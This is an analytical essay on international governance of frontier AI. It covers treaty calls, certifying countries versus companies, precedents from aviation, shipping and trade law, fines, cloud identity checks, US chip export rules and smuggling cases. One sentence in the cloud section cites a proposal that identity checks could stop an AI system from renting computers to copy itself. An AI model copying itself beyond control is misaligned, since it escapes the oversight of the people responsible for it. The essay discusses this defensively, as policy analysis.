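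Twenty-two names appeared under the call at its launch. Two were Finnish and one was that of Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, so the list covered 20 countries:

- **EU members:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain;
- **other European countries:** Iceland, Moldova and Norway;
- **elsewhere:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

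A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The list remains open.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). South Korea was also missing from the original list. The absences mean different things. France already has to apply the AI Act, and days later President Macron called for an international AI organisation, according to 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация*, a Bulgarian report citing Agence France-Presse. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency in 2027. Both governments may have preferred to lead their own initiative. The American absence was a matter of policy, and it is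 the most damaging because the developers behind the break-ins cited in the call are American.

According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The IAEA's inspectors can enter nuclear sites because the states concerned have signed agreements allowing it. They also measure physical things, such as the weight of uranium and the number of fuel rods. An AI agency would need similar consent from the United States and China, and an agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities. The signatories can help develop the measurements, but they cannot consent on behalf of the United States and China.

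### From New York to Paris and Bridgetown

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 participants, some by video. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), they included the leaders of Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway, the US treasury secretary, and executives from seven AI companies. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI safety and security.

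It goes into more detail than the September call. Governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, building on the institutes' network. The evaluations are to cover cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. Developers also promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to build in ways to shut them down.

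If the institutes carry this out, a country without a testing laboratory could look up a model's results instead of repeating the tests. The repository would be much less useful without CAISI's results, and the reported order to stop publishing makes it doubtful that they would be included. The treasury secretary's attendance did not commit the United States to lifting that order.

Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the call, but that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could oversee models differently. Her point is easier to reconcile with common tests than with a common licence.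 Three days after the meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to explore closer cooperation between their AI institutes and to look for ways their international initiatives could reinforce each other (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*).

Macron told a summit held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call by late November. He argued that accepting its principles should be a condition of market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. That condition would supply the missing penalty, but officials would need something more exact than principles to check, so the promised evaluation framework would have to come first.

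At the same summit, Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework "within the next year" for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for it.

A late-November vote in the General Assembly's economic committee showed how hard that will be. The committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, citing the UN's release, while *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft, according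 to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The draft excludes military uses, opposes a few countries and companies monopolising AI, and calls for wider access for developing countries.

The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. Its resolutions on such matters do not bind governments, and reports of this one mention no test for frontier models. The vote is more useful as evidence that many governments at the UN want access to AI at least as much as control over it. A safety standard that offered them no models, training or computing power would probably struggle to win votes. The September call included a promise not to widen the gap in access, which was meant to address this concern. There is no public sign that, by early December, any country had formally proposed the institution the call describes.

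### What the companies proposed

AI developers have been quicker than diplomats to propose who would set a common standard. In five weeks of June and July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that all three want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it considers too dangerous.

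Amodei and Hassabis disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei wants a federal agency that could block releases, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves new aircraft. Developers would then need a licence to release a model. Hassabis has proposed a standards body, which would leave the industry more room to write the tests itself.

At the G7 summit on 17 June, Altman had also asked for an international forum that "establishes globally accepted standards for testing", analyses capabilities and risks impartially, and helps governments cooperate, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). The two ideas are compatible if an American body applies standards that the forum has agreed, but they conflict if the American body writes the standards and the forum is asked to accept them.

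A self-regulatory organisation under government supervision can combine industry expertise with public authority. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body with more than 3,000 member firms, writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects its members and fines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves the rules and can overturn the penalties. Nearly every broker that deals with the public must belong to FINRA, so a firm it expels generally can no longer do that business.

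In an AI version, the organisation might write a set of tests for a federal agency to approve. Before each release, an independent laboratory would run the tests and report the results. The organisation would then decide whether to certify the model, and the developer could appeal to the agency. Congress would have to make the certificate compulsory, because otherwise a developer that failed could leave the organisation. The industry already has a voluntary body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes research and good practice but cannot stop a member from releasing a model.

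Speed is a good argument for this arrangement. A small group of engineers could rewrite a test within weeks of finding a new danger, while the European committees have spent more than three years on standards for simpler systems. The people who know most about testing frontier models also tend to work for the companies that make them or for a few specialist firms, and a private body could offer them salaries that most governments cannot.

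The same concentration of expertise makes capture likely, meaning the body would come to serve the firms it regulates. FINRA has thousands of members, and few of them provide much of its budget. A frontier AI body might have six, each paying a large share of the costs and employing many of the people who understand the tests. They could agree on tests that their own models pass easily and that newcomers find expensive. Supervision by a federal agency helps only if the agency can judge the work. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Amodei's agency would also be tempted to rely on the developers' engineers.

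The problem of American leadership is harder to fix. An American body would cover most of the leading developers from the start, which no UN institution could promise. But foreign governments would have to trust certificates from a body in which they had no vote, only months after a decision in Washington cut their citizens off from Anthropic's models. Macron called that decision "strictly nationalist". Publishing the tests and giving foreign institutes seats on the committee that writes them would make the certificates easier for Canada or Germany to accept, but would help much less with China. Alibaba and DeepSeek are unlikely to give unreleased models to a body that the US government supervises, and under China's proposed export rules they might need a licence from the commerce ministry to do so.

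## A proposal to certify countries rather than companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each government license its own developers and that an international body check the governments. Developers would deal only with their own government, and Chinese developers already submit their chatbots to theirs. Countries that passed the check would become certified jurisdictions and would restrict trade with countries that had not. Trager and colleagues leave out military AI because they expect agreement on it to take much longer. Two of the 12 authors worked at Microsoft.

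### Licences at home, penalties at the border

The body, which Trager and colleagues call the International AI Organization (IAIO), would set minimum rules together with national regulators and companies. Many kinds of rule could fit the scheme. The version they sketch requires every country to issue three licences:

- **For models:** a developer needs permission to build and release a model above a compute threshold, for example $10^{24}$ FLOP, and describes the data, training method and hardware to the regulator in advance.
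- **For companies:** a firm that trains large models needs a licence that depends on its security and its record of compliance.
- **For data centres:** an operator with more than about 1,000 advanced chips has to account for every one it buys, and may not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

The sample thresholds show the paper's age. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 of the Nvidia chips that South Korea is giving its developers, each again performing about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second. It would reach the threshold for a model in

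$$\frac{10^{24}}{1{,}000 \times 10^{15}} = 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 12 days. The rule would now cover many models far behind the frontier. Trager and colleagues expected to adjust the number over time.

IAIO auditors would check whether a country had passed the required laws and whether it could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues take the second check from FATF. Certified countries, rather than the IAIO, would impose the penalties. They would refuse imports whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

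In a stronger version, a country must write both trade restrictions into its own law to get a certificate. Governments often hesitate to punish one another because the one that acts bears the burden while all of them benefit. This rule makes the penalty automatic, so a government that wants to spare an ally has to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that such an agreement would be harder to launch. If one or two large markets left, others might follow, and the agreement could revert to the weaker version or collapse.

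### One country from application to expulsion

Marova is an invented country with one frontier developer, four large data centres and a ministry that employs eight AI engineers. The timetable and figures in this example are also invented.

Marova's parliament passes the three licensing laws and the trade restrictions. The government's eight engineers cannot examine a frontier model properly, so it asks the IAIO to monitor the developer, a service that Trager and colleagues propose for countries without a full regulator. IAIO staff do the technical checks, but only Marova can fine the developer or revoke its licence.

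The auditors find that manufacturers have sold 40,000 advanced chips to Marova but that its licensed data centres have declared only 37,000. The government traces 2,500 of the missing chips to universities and small firms below the licensing limit. The other 500 went to a reseller who cannot explain where they are, and the government prosecutes him. Marova gets its certificate, so its developer can sell to every member country.

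Two years later, a new government wants the developer to catch up with its American competitors. The regulator lets a training run begin before the security check is complete and ignores a warning from the IAIO's staff. At the next audit, Marova gets six months to stop the run. It refuses and loses its certificate.

Little changes in Marova the next day, because the data centres still have their chips and the developer still has its model. The damage grows as the chips age and foreign customers leave. A German carmaker that uses the Marovan model in its dashboards has to replace it. The developer now has a strong reason to lobby for compliance, as banks lobby in countries on FATF's lists, according to Morse.

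But the developer could also move its staff and model to another certified country, which would be harmless only if that country enforced the rules. Or it could publish the weights, and companies anywhere could use them without buying anything from Marova.

### The record in aviation

Civil aviation is the closest model for the scheme. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 members, writes safety standards and audits whether each member can supervise its airlines. In recent years the average member has had roughly 70% of the required oversight in place. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, so penalties come from other governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign authorities against ICAO's standards itself and restricts flights by airlines from countries that fail. The European Union can ban a single airline or all of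 a country's airlines.

In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating. Mexican airlines could keep their American routes but could not add any, while their American competitors could. Mexico amended its aviation law, and the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. Indonesia took longer. The European Union banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 after a series of crashes, began readmitting individual airlines in 2009, and lifted the rest of the ban in 2018. ICAO's score for Indonesia rose from about 45% in 2014 to about 80% in 2017, so the country improved its supervision as well as its laws. The bans were probably not the only cause, because Indonesia had its own reasons to want fewer crashes.

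Poorer countries may need help as well as pressure. Trager and colleagues recount that after ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and three other countries donated courses. Kyrgyzstan resolved the serious concern that the auditors had raised, but the European Union was not bound by ICAO's approval and kept Kyrgyz airlines banned for years afterwards. Similarly, an IAIO certificate would not oblige the United States to sell chips to a certified country.

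Aviation also shows that even the strongest regulator can make mistakes. Other countries largely relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, in March 2019, China was the first to ground the aircraft, and the FAA was among the last. An audit of whether a country has a capable regulator can miss a bad decision by that regulator, so members of an AI scheme would need to keep the power to block a certified country's model in an emergency.

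### The record in shipping

A ship follows the law of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can choose the flag. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, the largest "flags of convenience", register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping tonnage. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has audited all its members since 2016, but it generally publishes the findings without naming the country. Ports do most of the enforcing. European port authorities have coordinated inspections of foreign ships since 1982, and they detain ships with serious faults. They also rank flags by how often their ships fail inspection, and inspect ships from the worst-ranked flags more often.

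Some flags of convenience have become respectable under this pressure. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have long ranked well in Europe, although Panama dropped a grade in 2023. So a country that competes for foreign business with a convenient registry may still enforce the rules if a bad record would lose it customers.

This pressure fails where ports do not apply it. Since 2022, many tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil have moved to little-known registries such as Gabon's, and some have sailed under false flags. They could keep trading because buyers in India and China still took the oil. An uncertified AI developer could likewise keep doing business if a few countries with large markets ignored the scheme.

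An AI company can move its legal seat almost as easily as a shipowner can change a ship's flag, which takes days and does not require moving the ship. Data centres are harder to move, so Trager and colleagues partly address the problem of companies relocating on paper by basing the import rule on where a model was trained.

They also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties fail to produce their intended effects and that those with trade or financial penalties are the most likely to succeed. This finding supports the design, but governments may accept such penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey.

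### Belfield's version, with chips as the penalty

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor national licensing regimes and share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar countries without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. The agreement would start with a registry that gave each of these chips a unique number, and would later add random audits and security features built into the chips.

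Chips are much easier to control than products that contain AI, because they are physical objects and many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies. Belfield notes that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list, by comparison, has between six and 59 manufacturers. He also doubts that a developer could hide a frontier training run, because he expects the largest run of 2030 to need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce.

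However, a chip embargo doesn't affect the chips a country already has, and it does little to a country that makes its own, as China increasingly does. Belfield concedes that his case would weaken if developers learned to train good models with less computation or across many small sites. The import ban in Trager and colleagues' design could still hurt those developers, because it targets sales.

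Belfield's agency would still leave licensing to governments. By contrast, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development of a model it found too risky. That would avoid relying on a lax regulator at home, but the United States and China would have to let foreign officials stop their companies' work.

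### Who would certify the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China would pass today under the standard that Trager and colleagues sketch. The American review is legally voluntary, and Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the country has no trusted, standard process for judging the security risks of frontier models. The Chinese filing covers only services for the public. If the founding members refused to certify either country, they would have to reject most of the world's best models, but if they certified both anyway, no other country would take the certificate seriously.

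Trager and colleagues expect large industrial states to build capable regulators, and they would give the most advanced countries a greater say in the IAIO. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar by reserving board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. Their proposal would also keep IAIO inspectors away from the leading developers. The inspectors would audit the American regulator, for instance, and only that regulator would see an American company's secrets.

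There is some precedent for great powers accepting this kind of audit. The United States and China both belong to FATF and ICAO, and China recognises foreign pilots' licences that meet ICAO's minimum standards. Penalties are harder for them to accept. In 2016, FATF's assessors found that the United States did not comply with the rules on identifying companies' real owners, but FATF never put it on the grey list.

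Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, try to show that an agreement could constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that others could verify and independently audit. Their model covers development and release directly, whereas Trager and colleagues' auditors look mainly at the regulator. The companion article, Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), argues that mutual restraint is rational for both the United States and China. If so, the two countries could accept audits for their own protection, without a threat from smaller countries.

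RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* examines when such restraint could last, using a game-theory model of two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it complies, races openly or cheats in secret. A state that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove to its rival that it is complying. Countries therefore need national licensing before an international certificate can mean much.

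Punishment also deters less as AGI approaches. In a much simpler example than RAND's, suppose a state gains 6 by cheating secretly, has a one-half chance of being discovered, and, if discovered, loses 4 a year to punishment until AGI arrives. With five years left, the expected loss is $0.5 \times 4 \times 5 = 10$, which is more than the gain. With two years left, the expected loss falls to 4, so the state is better off cheating. By this reasoning, a certificate that a country could lose only after years of audits and warnings would do little to deter a state that thought AGI was near.

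Politics is a bigger obstacle than the equipment for checking compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, although some would need major investment in monitoring equipment. RAND suggests helping a rival with the cost of oversight, because restraint depends on the state for which transparency costs more.

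Other countries could start without the two powers. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members should require independent audits and pre-release tests for access to their combined markets. An American developer could then qualify on its own even if its government had no certificate, just as Indonesian airlines returned to Europe one by one. This is the most practical way to begin, but it means certifying companies rather than countries, and the participating countries would need their own experts to do it.

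### Finding the AI inside an import

The import ban that Trager and colleagues describe covers AI used in developing a product as well as AI inside it. A customs officer inspecting a shipment of furniture cannot tell whether an engineer designed the hinges with an uncertified model.

Software is no easier. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in a customer-service application and that Perplexity, DoorDash and the legal-software company Harvey also use Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use. If China had no certificate, an importing country would have to treat these American products as tainted too. Even honest sellers would make mistakes. If a product has 40 software components and the seller identifies the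 AI behind each correctly 99% of the time, the whole declaration will be right about 67% of the time ($0.99^{40}$).

Trager and colleagues point to forestry, where auditors follow certified wood from forest to shop, and to digital methods for marking who made a file and whether it has been altered. Such marks are useful to honest sellers, but they can't be used to catch a seller who removes them. A narrower rule would be more workable. It could cover only products that run a frontier model when the customer uses them, require sellers to name the model, and punish false declarations. The members would no longer try to check goods such as furniture, which don't run a model, but they could still check the main commercial uses.

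### The shrimp precedent in trade law

World Trade Organization rules normally forbid a member from favouring one country's goods over the same goods from another, and a ban on goods from uncertified countries plainly does this. Trager and colleagues discuss the issue in an appendix. The nearest precedent is an American ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged that ban.

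In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim of the ban but found the way the United States applied it unjustifiable. American officials had required other countries to adopt essentially the same rules as the United States, and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. They had also turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets only because the country of origin had no certificate. The United States then accepted programmes about as effective as its own and offered to negotiate with the other countries. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

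A lawful AI scheme would therefore probably have to accept national rules that differ but achieve similar results, as Trager and colleagues already intend. It might also have to admit a safe model from an uncertified country. That exception would make the ban fairer but weaken it, because a developer that could qualify without its country being certified would have less reason to press its government to join.

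Governments could also invoke national security, where they claim wide discretion. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses a case can stall by appealing. Retaliation is probably a greater danger than a lawsuit. The United States has already threatened tariffs over digital rules much milder than a ban on American AI.

### Countries that build no models

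*The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) argues that most countries in Africa and the wider Global South use frontier models without producing them, yet may suffer more than their share of the resulting fraud, cyberattacks and job losses. It calls for a strong UN role. Trager and colleagues are less sure about such a role, because the permanent members of the Security Council disagree more about AI than about nuclear power or aviation. They consider an independent non-profit body whose board would include countries with and without frontier developers.

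They also argue that poor countries could join cheaply by letting the IAIO monitor companies for them. That deals well with the cost, but a country with no frontier developer might still need a certificate. Suppose a Kenyan company adapts an American model to Swahili and sells the result in Europe. If the adaptation counts as training, Kenya needs a certificate. The IAIO could avoid this by automatically certifying countries with no data centre above the licensing limit, as long as they reported any plans to build one.

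Poor countries would also want something in return. Under the "Chips for Peace" plan, published by Lawfare in 2024, governments would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. The proposal by Trager and colleagues includes a similar promise. It would be a stronger incentive if certification came with a fixed amount of computing power or guaranteed access to models, since a country that did not benefit from its certificate would lose nothing by ignoring the rules.

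### Keeping up with the models

The IAIO could be even slower than the formal standards bodies. According to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, the United Nations first convened experts on state conduct in cyberspace in 2004 and did not get 11 voluntary norms from them until 2015.

ICAO has a faster procedure. Its 36-member council can adopt a new standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect unless a majority of ICAO's member countries object, and a country that cannot follow it has to notify the others. The IAIO could use the same method for its tests and thresholds and keep only the basic duties in the founding agreement. ICAO has also replaced occasional audits with continuous monitoring, which would suit AI better.

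The rule-writers would still need to know what developers were about to build. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an American blueprint, proposes that developers report to the US government every quarter on how far AI has automated their research, and report any major change within four business days. National regulators could pass the main findings to the IAIO without revealing the companies' secrets.

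A faster procedure would not remove the incentive to do only the minimum. A certified country that added a test for a newly discovered danger would delay its own developers, while competing countries kept their certificates without the test. Under ICAO's voting rule, the country could propose requiring the test for all certified countries, but two-thirds of the council would have to agree, probably including governments whose developers expected to fail it.

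## Enforcing the rule against a developer abroad or a model already released

The European Union does not require a licence to release a frontier model, but suppose it did. Corvane, an invented AI developer with a turnover of 40 billion euros, is based in a country with no licensing rule and ignores the EU requirement. It first sells access to a model over the internet and keeps the weights on its own servers. A year later it publishes the weights of its next model.

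### A model sold online

The European Union can pass a law covering any developer with European customers, as it did with the AI Act, but it may not be able to collect fines from developers abroad. Courts rarely enforce another country's regulatory penalties, so the developer must have an office, a bank account or some other asset within the regulator's reach. Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the web, had no such assets in Europe. Data-protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it a total of more than 90 million euros between 2022 and 2024. Clearview disputed their jurisdiction, and there is no public sign that it has paid.

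The European Union and South Korea both require foreign developers to appoint a local representative, which gives the regulator someone to deal with. But a company that ignores the licensing requirement can ignore this duty too. By August 2026, only Anthropic had registered a representative in South Korea.

If Corvane won't pay, the host state can try to cut it off from customers. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores that week, but people could still reach the service through a virtual private network. Governments can also ban a product from their own devices, as Australia and Taiwan did within weeks of DeepSeek's rise to fame. Such a ban is quick and needs no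 cooperation from the developer, but it protects only the government's own systems.

European businesses that build on Corvane's model are easier to reach than Corvane. The Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a defective product injures someone and its maker is outside the Union, the victim can sue the importer. A company that builds a defective model into its own product is liable as that product's manufacturer. But the directive only compensates people for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. It doesn't cover the use of an unlicensed model that has caused no such harm, so a licensing law would need its own penalty for businesses that use one.

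### When a fine deters

Suppose now that Corvane does have assets in Europe. Waiting for a licence would delay the model by three weeks, and releasing it without one adds 10% to Corvane's revenue during those weeks. The gain is

$$40 \text{ billion} \times \frac{3}{52} \times 0.10 \approx 231 \text{ million euros}.$$

The current European maximum of 3% of turnover would allow a fine of 1.2 billion. If Corvane compares only the gain with the expected fine, it will wait for the licence when

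$$p > \frac{231}{1{,}200} \approx 19\%,$$

where $p$ is the chance that it actually pays. Several things have to go right for the regulator. If it has an 80% chance of proving the breach, a 50% chance of then imposing the full fine, and a 40% chance of collecting it, $p$ is only 16% and Corvane releases the model early.

The result depends heavily on the size of the fine, and regulators seldom impose the maximum.

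| Fine as a share of turnover | Amount in euros | Chance of payment needed to deter Corvane |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, the AI Act's maximum for prohibited uses of AI | 2.8 billion | 8% |
| 3% | 1.2 billion | 19% |
| 1.5% | 600 million | 38% |
| 1% | 400 million | 58% |
| 0.3% | 120 million | No chance is high enough |

A fine below about 0.58% of turnover costs Corvane less than waiting, even if it is certain to pay the fine. South Korea's maximum fine is far below that.

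The calculation also treats all the extra revenue as profit. If only half of it is profit, a 10% chance of paying the 1.2 billion fine is enough to deter Corvane. A fine due in three years, discounted at 10% a year, is worth about 900 million today, which raises the necessary chance to 26%. The most important assumption is that the gain ends after three weeks. If the customers who came early stay, and revenue is 10% higher for a whole year, Corvane gains four billion and would release early even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine.

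Stopping sales is a stronger threat. If Corvane earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, a six-month suspension costs it four billion in sales, and a 6% chance of that outweighs the original gain. The regulator also doesn't have to collect anything abroad. But European businesses would lose the model too, and the more they depend on it, the less believable the threat is.

### Identity checks in the cloud

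Corvane may train its models on computers rented from a cloud company. If that company is in a country that enforces licensing, the country can regulate it instead of Corvane. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that American cloud companies check customers' identities, as banks do. They would verify who was using more than a set amount of computation, report high-risk customers to the government and turn some away. They already count chip-hours for billing, so they could estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's data. They could also stop the service at any time, which gives them more control than a government has over chips already exported. The paper also suggests that the checks could prevent an AI system from renting computers to copy itself.

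The obvious way to evade the checks is to split a training run between several providers, so that each sees only a small customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies coordination between providers as the main difficulty, since checking a single customer's identity is technically simple. President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, included identity checks for foreign cloud customers. No country is publicly known to require cloud companies to ask whether a customer has a licence for the model it is training.

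The closest measure in force is a November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips. Before the rule, companies based in China could not buy the most advanced American chips but could rent them in third countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. In November 2026, a US senator complained to the commerce secretary about press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on chips rented this way, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

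The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each H100 performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, reaching the European threshold for systemic risk would take

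$$\frac{10^{25}}{750 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or just over a year. A company that stayed under the limit could not keep up with the frontier.

BIS anticipated some ways around the rule. The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the work across several sites. An operator that later starts serving a restricted customer needs a licence at that point, even for chips already installed. Operators that were serving such customers before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

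Suppliers must also keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns or controls them. Lawyers disagree about what happens if the data centre won't provide this information. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule then presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls a missing answer a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping.

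The rule may not survive a lawsuit, because it raises the same doubt about the Commerce Department's powers as the letter to Anthropic in June. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the remote-access bill that Congress has still not passed. BIS's announcement (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over issuing the rule.

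The rule depends on where a customer is based, so it would affect Corvane only if its home country were under an American arms embargo. A developer from any other country could rent as many chips as it liked without a licence for its models. But a cloud company that has to find out who controls each large customer could fairly easily ask whether that customer has a licence, so countries that wanted to enforce licensing through the cloud could build on checks the American rule already requires.

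### Denying the chips

If Corvane builds its own data centre, other countries can refuse to sell it chips. Belfield would use that penalty against countries without a certified licensing regime, but so far the United States has used chip controls mainly against China and other rivals. The terms of those controls also change with American policy. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended a presumption that licences for certain chips going to China would be refused, and introduced case-by-case review. According to an excerpt in the Federal Register, a supplier's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers for domestic use, and the recipient must screen out unauthorised remote users. From December 2025 to May 2026 the administration approved the shipment of nearly 900,000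 advanced chips for Chinese companies, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*, which cites figures released by a congressional committee. A developer facing a chip embargo could reasonably hope that its government would negotiate an end to the embargo.

It could also turn to smugglers. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a sales manager and a contractor with diverting servers to China. Under the alleged scheme, described in Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), a company in South-East Asia ordered servers worth 2.5 billion dollars, and at least 510 million dollars' worth ended up in China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accuses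 the men of forging documents and setting up dummy servers for inspectors to find. The contractor pleaded guilty in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment accused him of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect servers that were already in China.

Enforcement is also slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, in 2024. American and Singaporean officials inspected it in June 2025, but the United States did not blacklist it until November 2026. The Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

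Estimates of total chip smuggling are uncertain because they start from detected cases. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Epoch AI collected allegations from 2024 and 2025 covering missing or diverted chips with the computing power of almost 300,000 H100s, a quarter of what it estimated China had imported legally or made itself. Customs records also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

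The controls still limit China as a whole. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the country has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, including chips it rents abroad, out of roughly 20 million that the leading designers have produced. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

But a number of smuggled chips that is small for a country can be enough for one company. At the same assumed useful speed as before, 30,000 H100s, a tenth of the number in Epoch AI's allegations, could perform $10^{26}$ operations in about three months. Corvane would have to connect and power them without attracting attention, though it might not need to hide them if its own government did not object.

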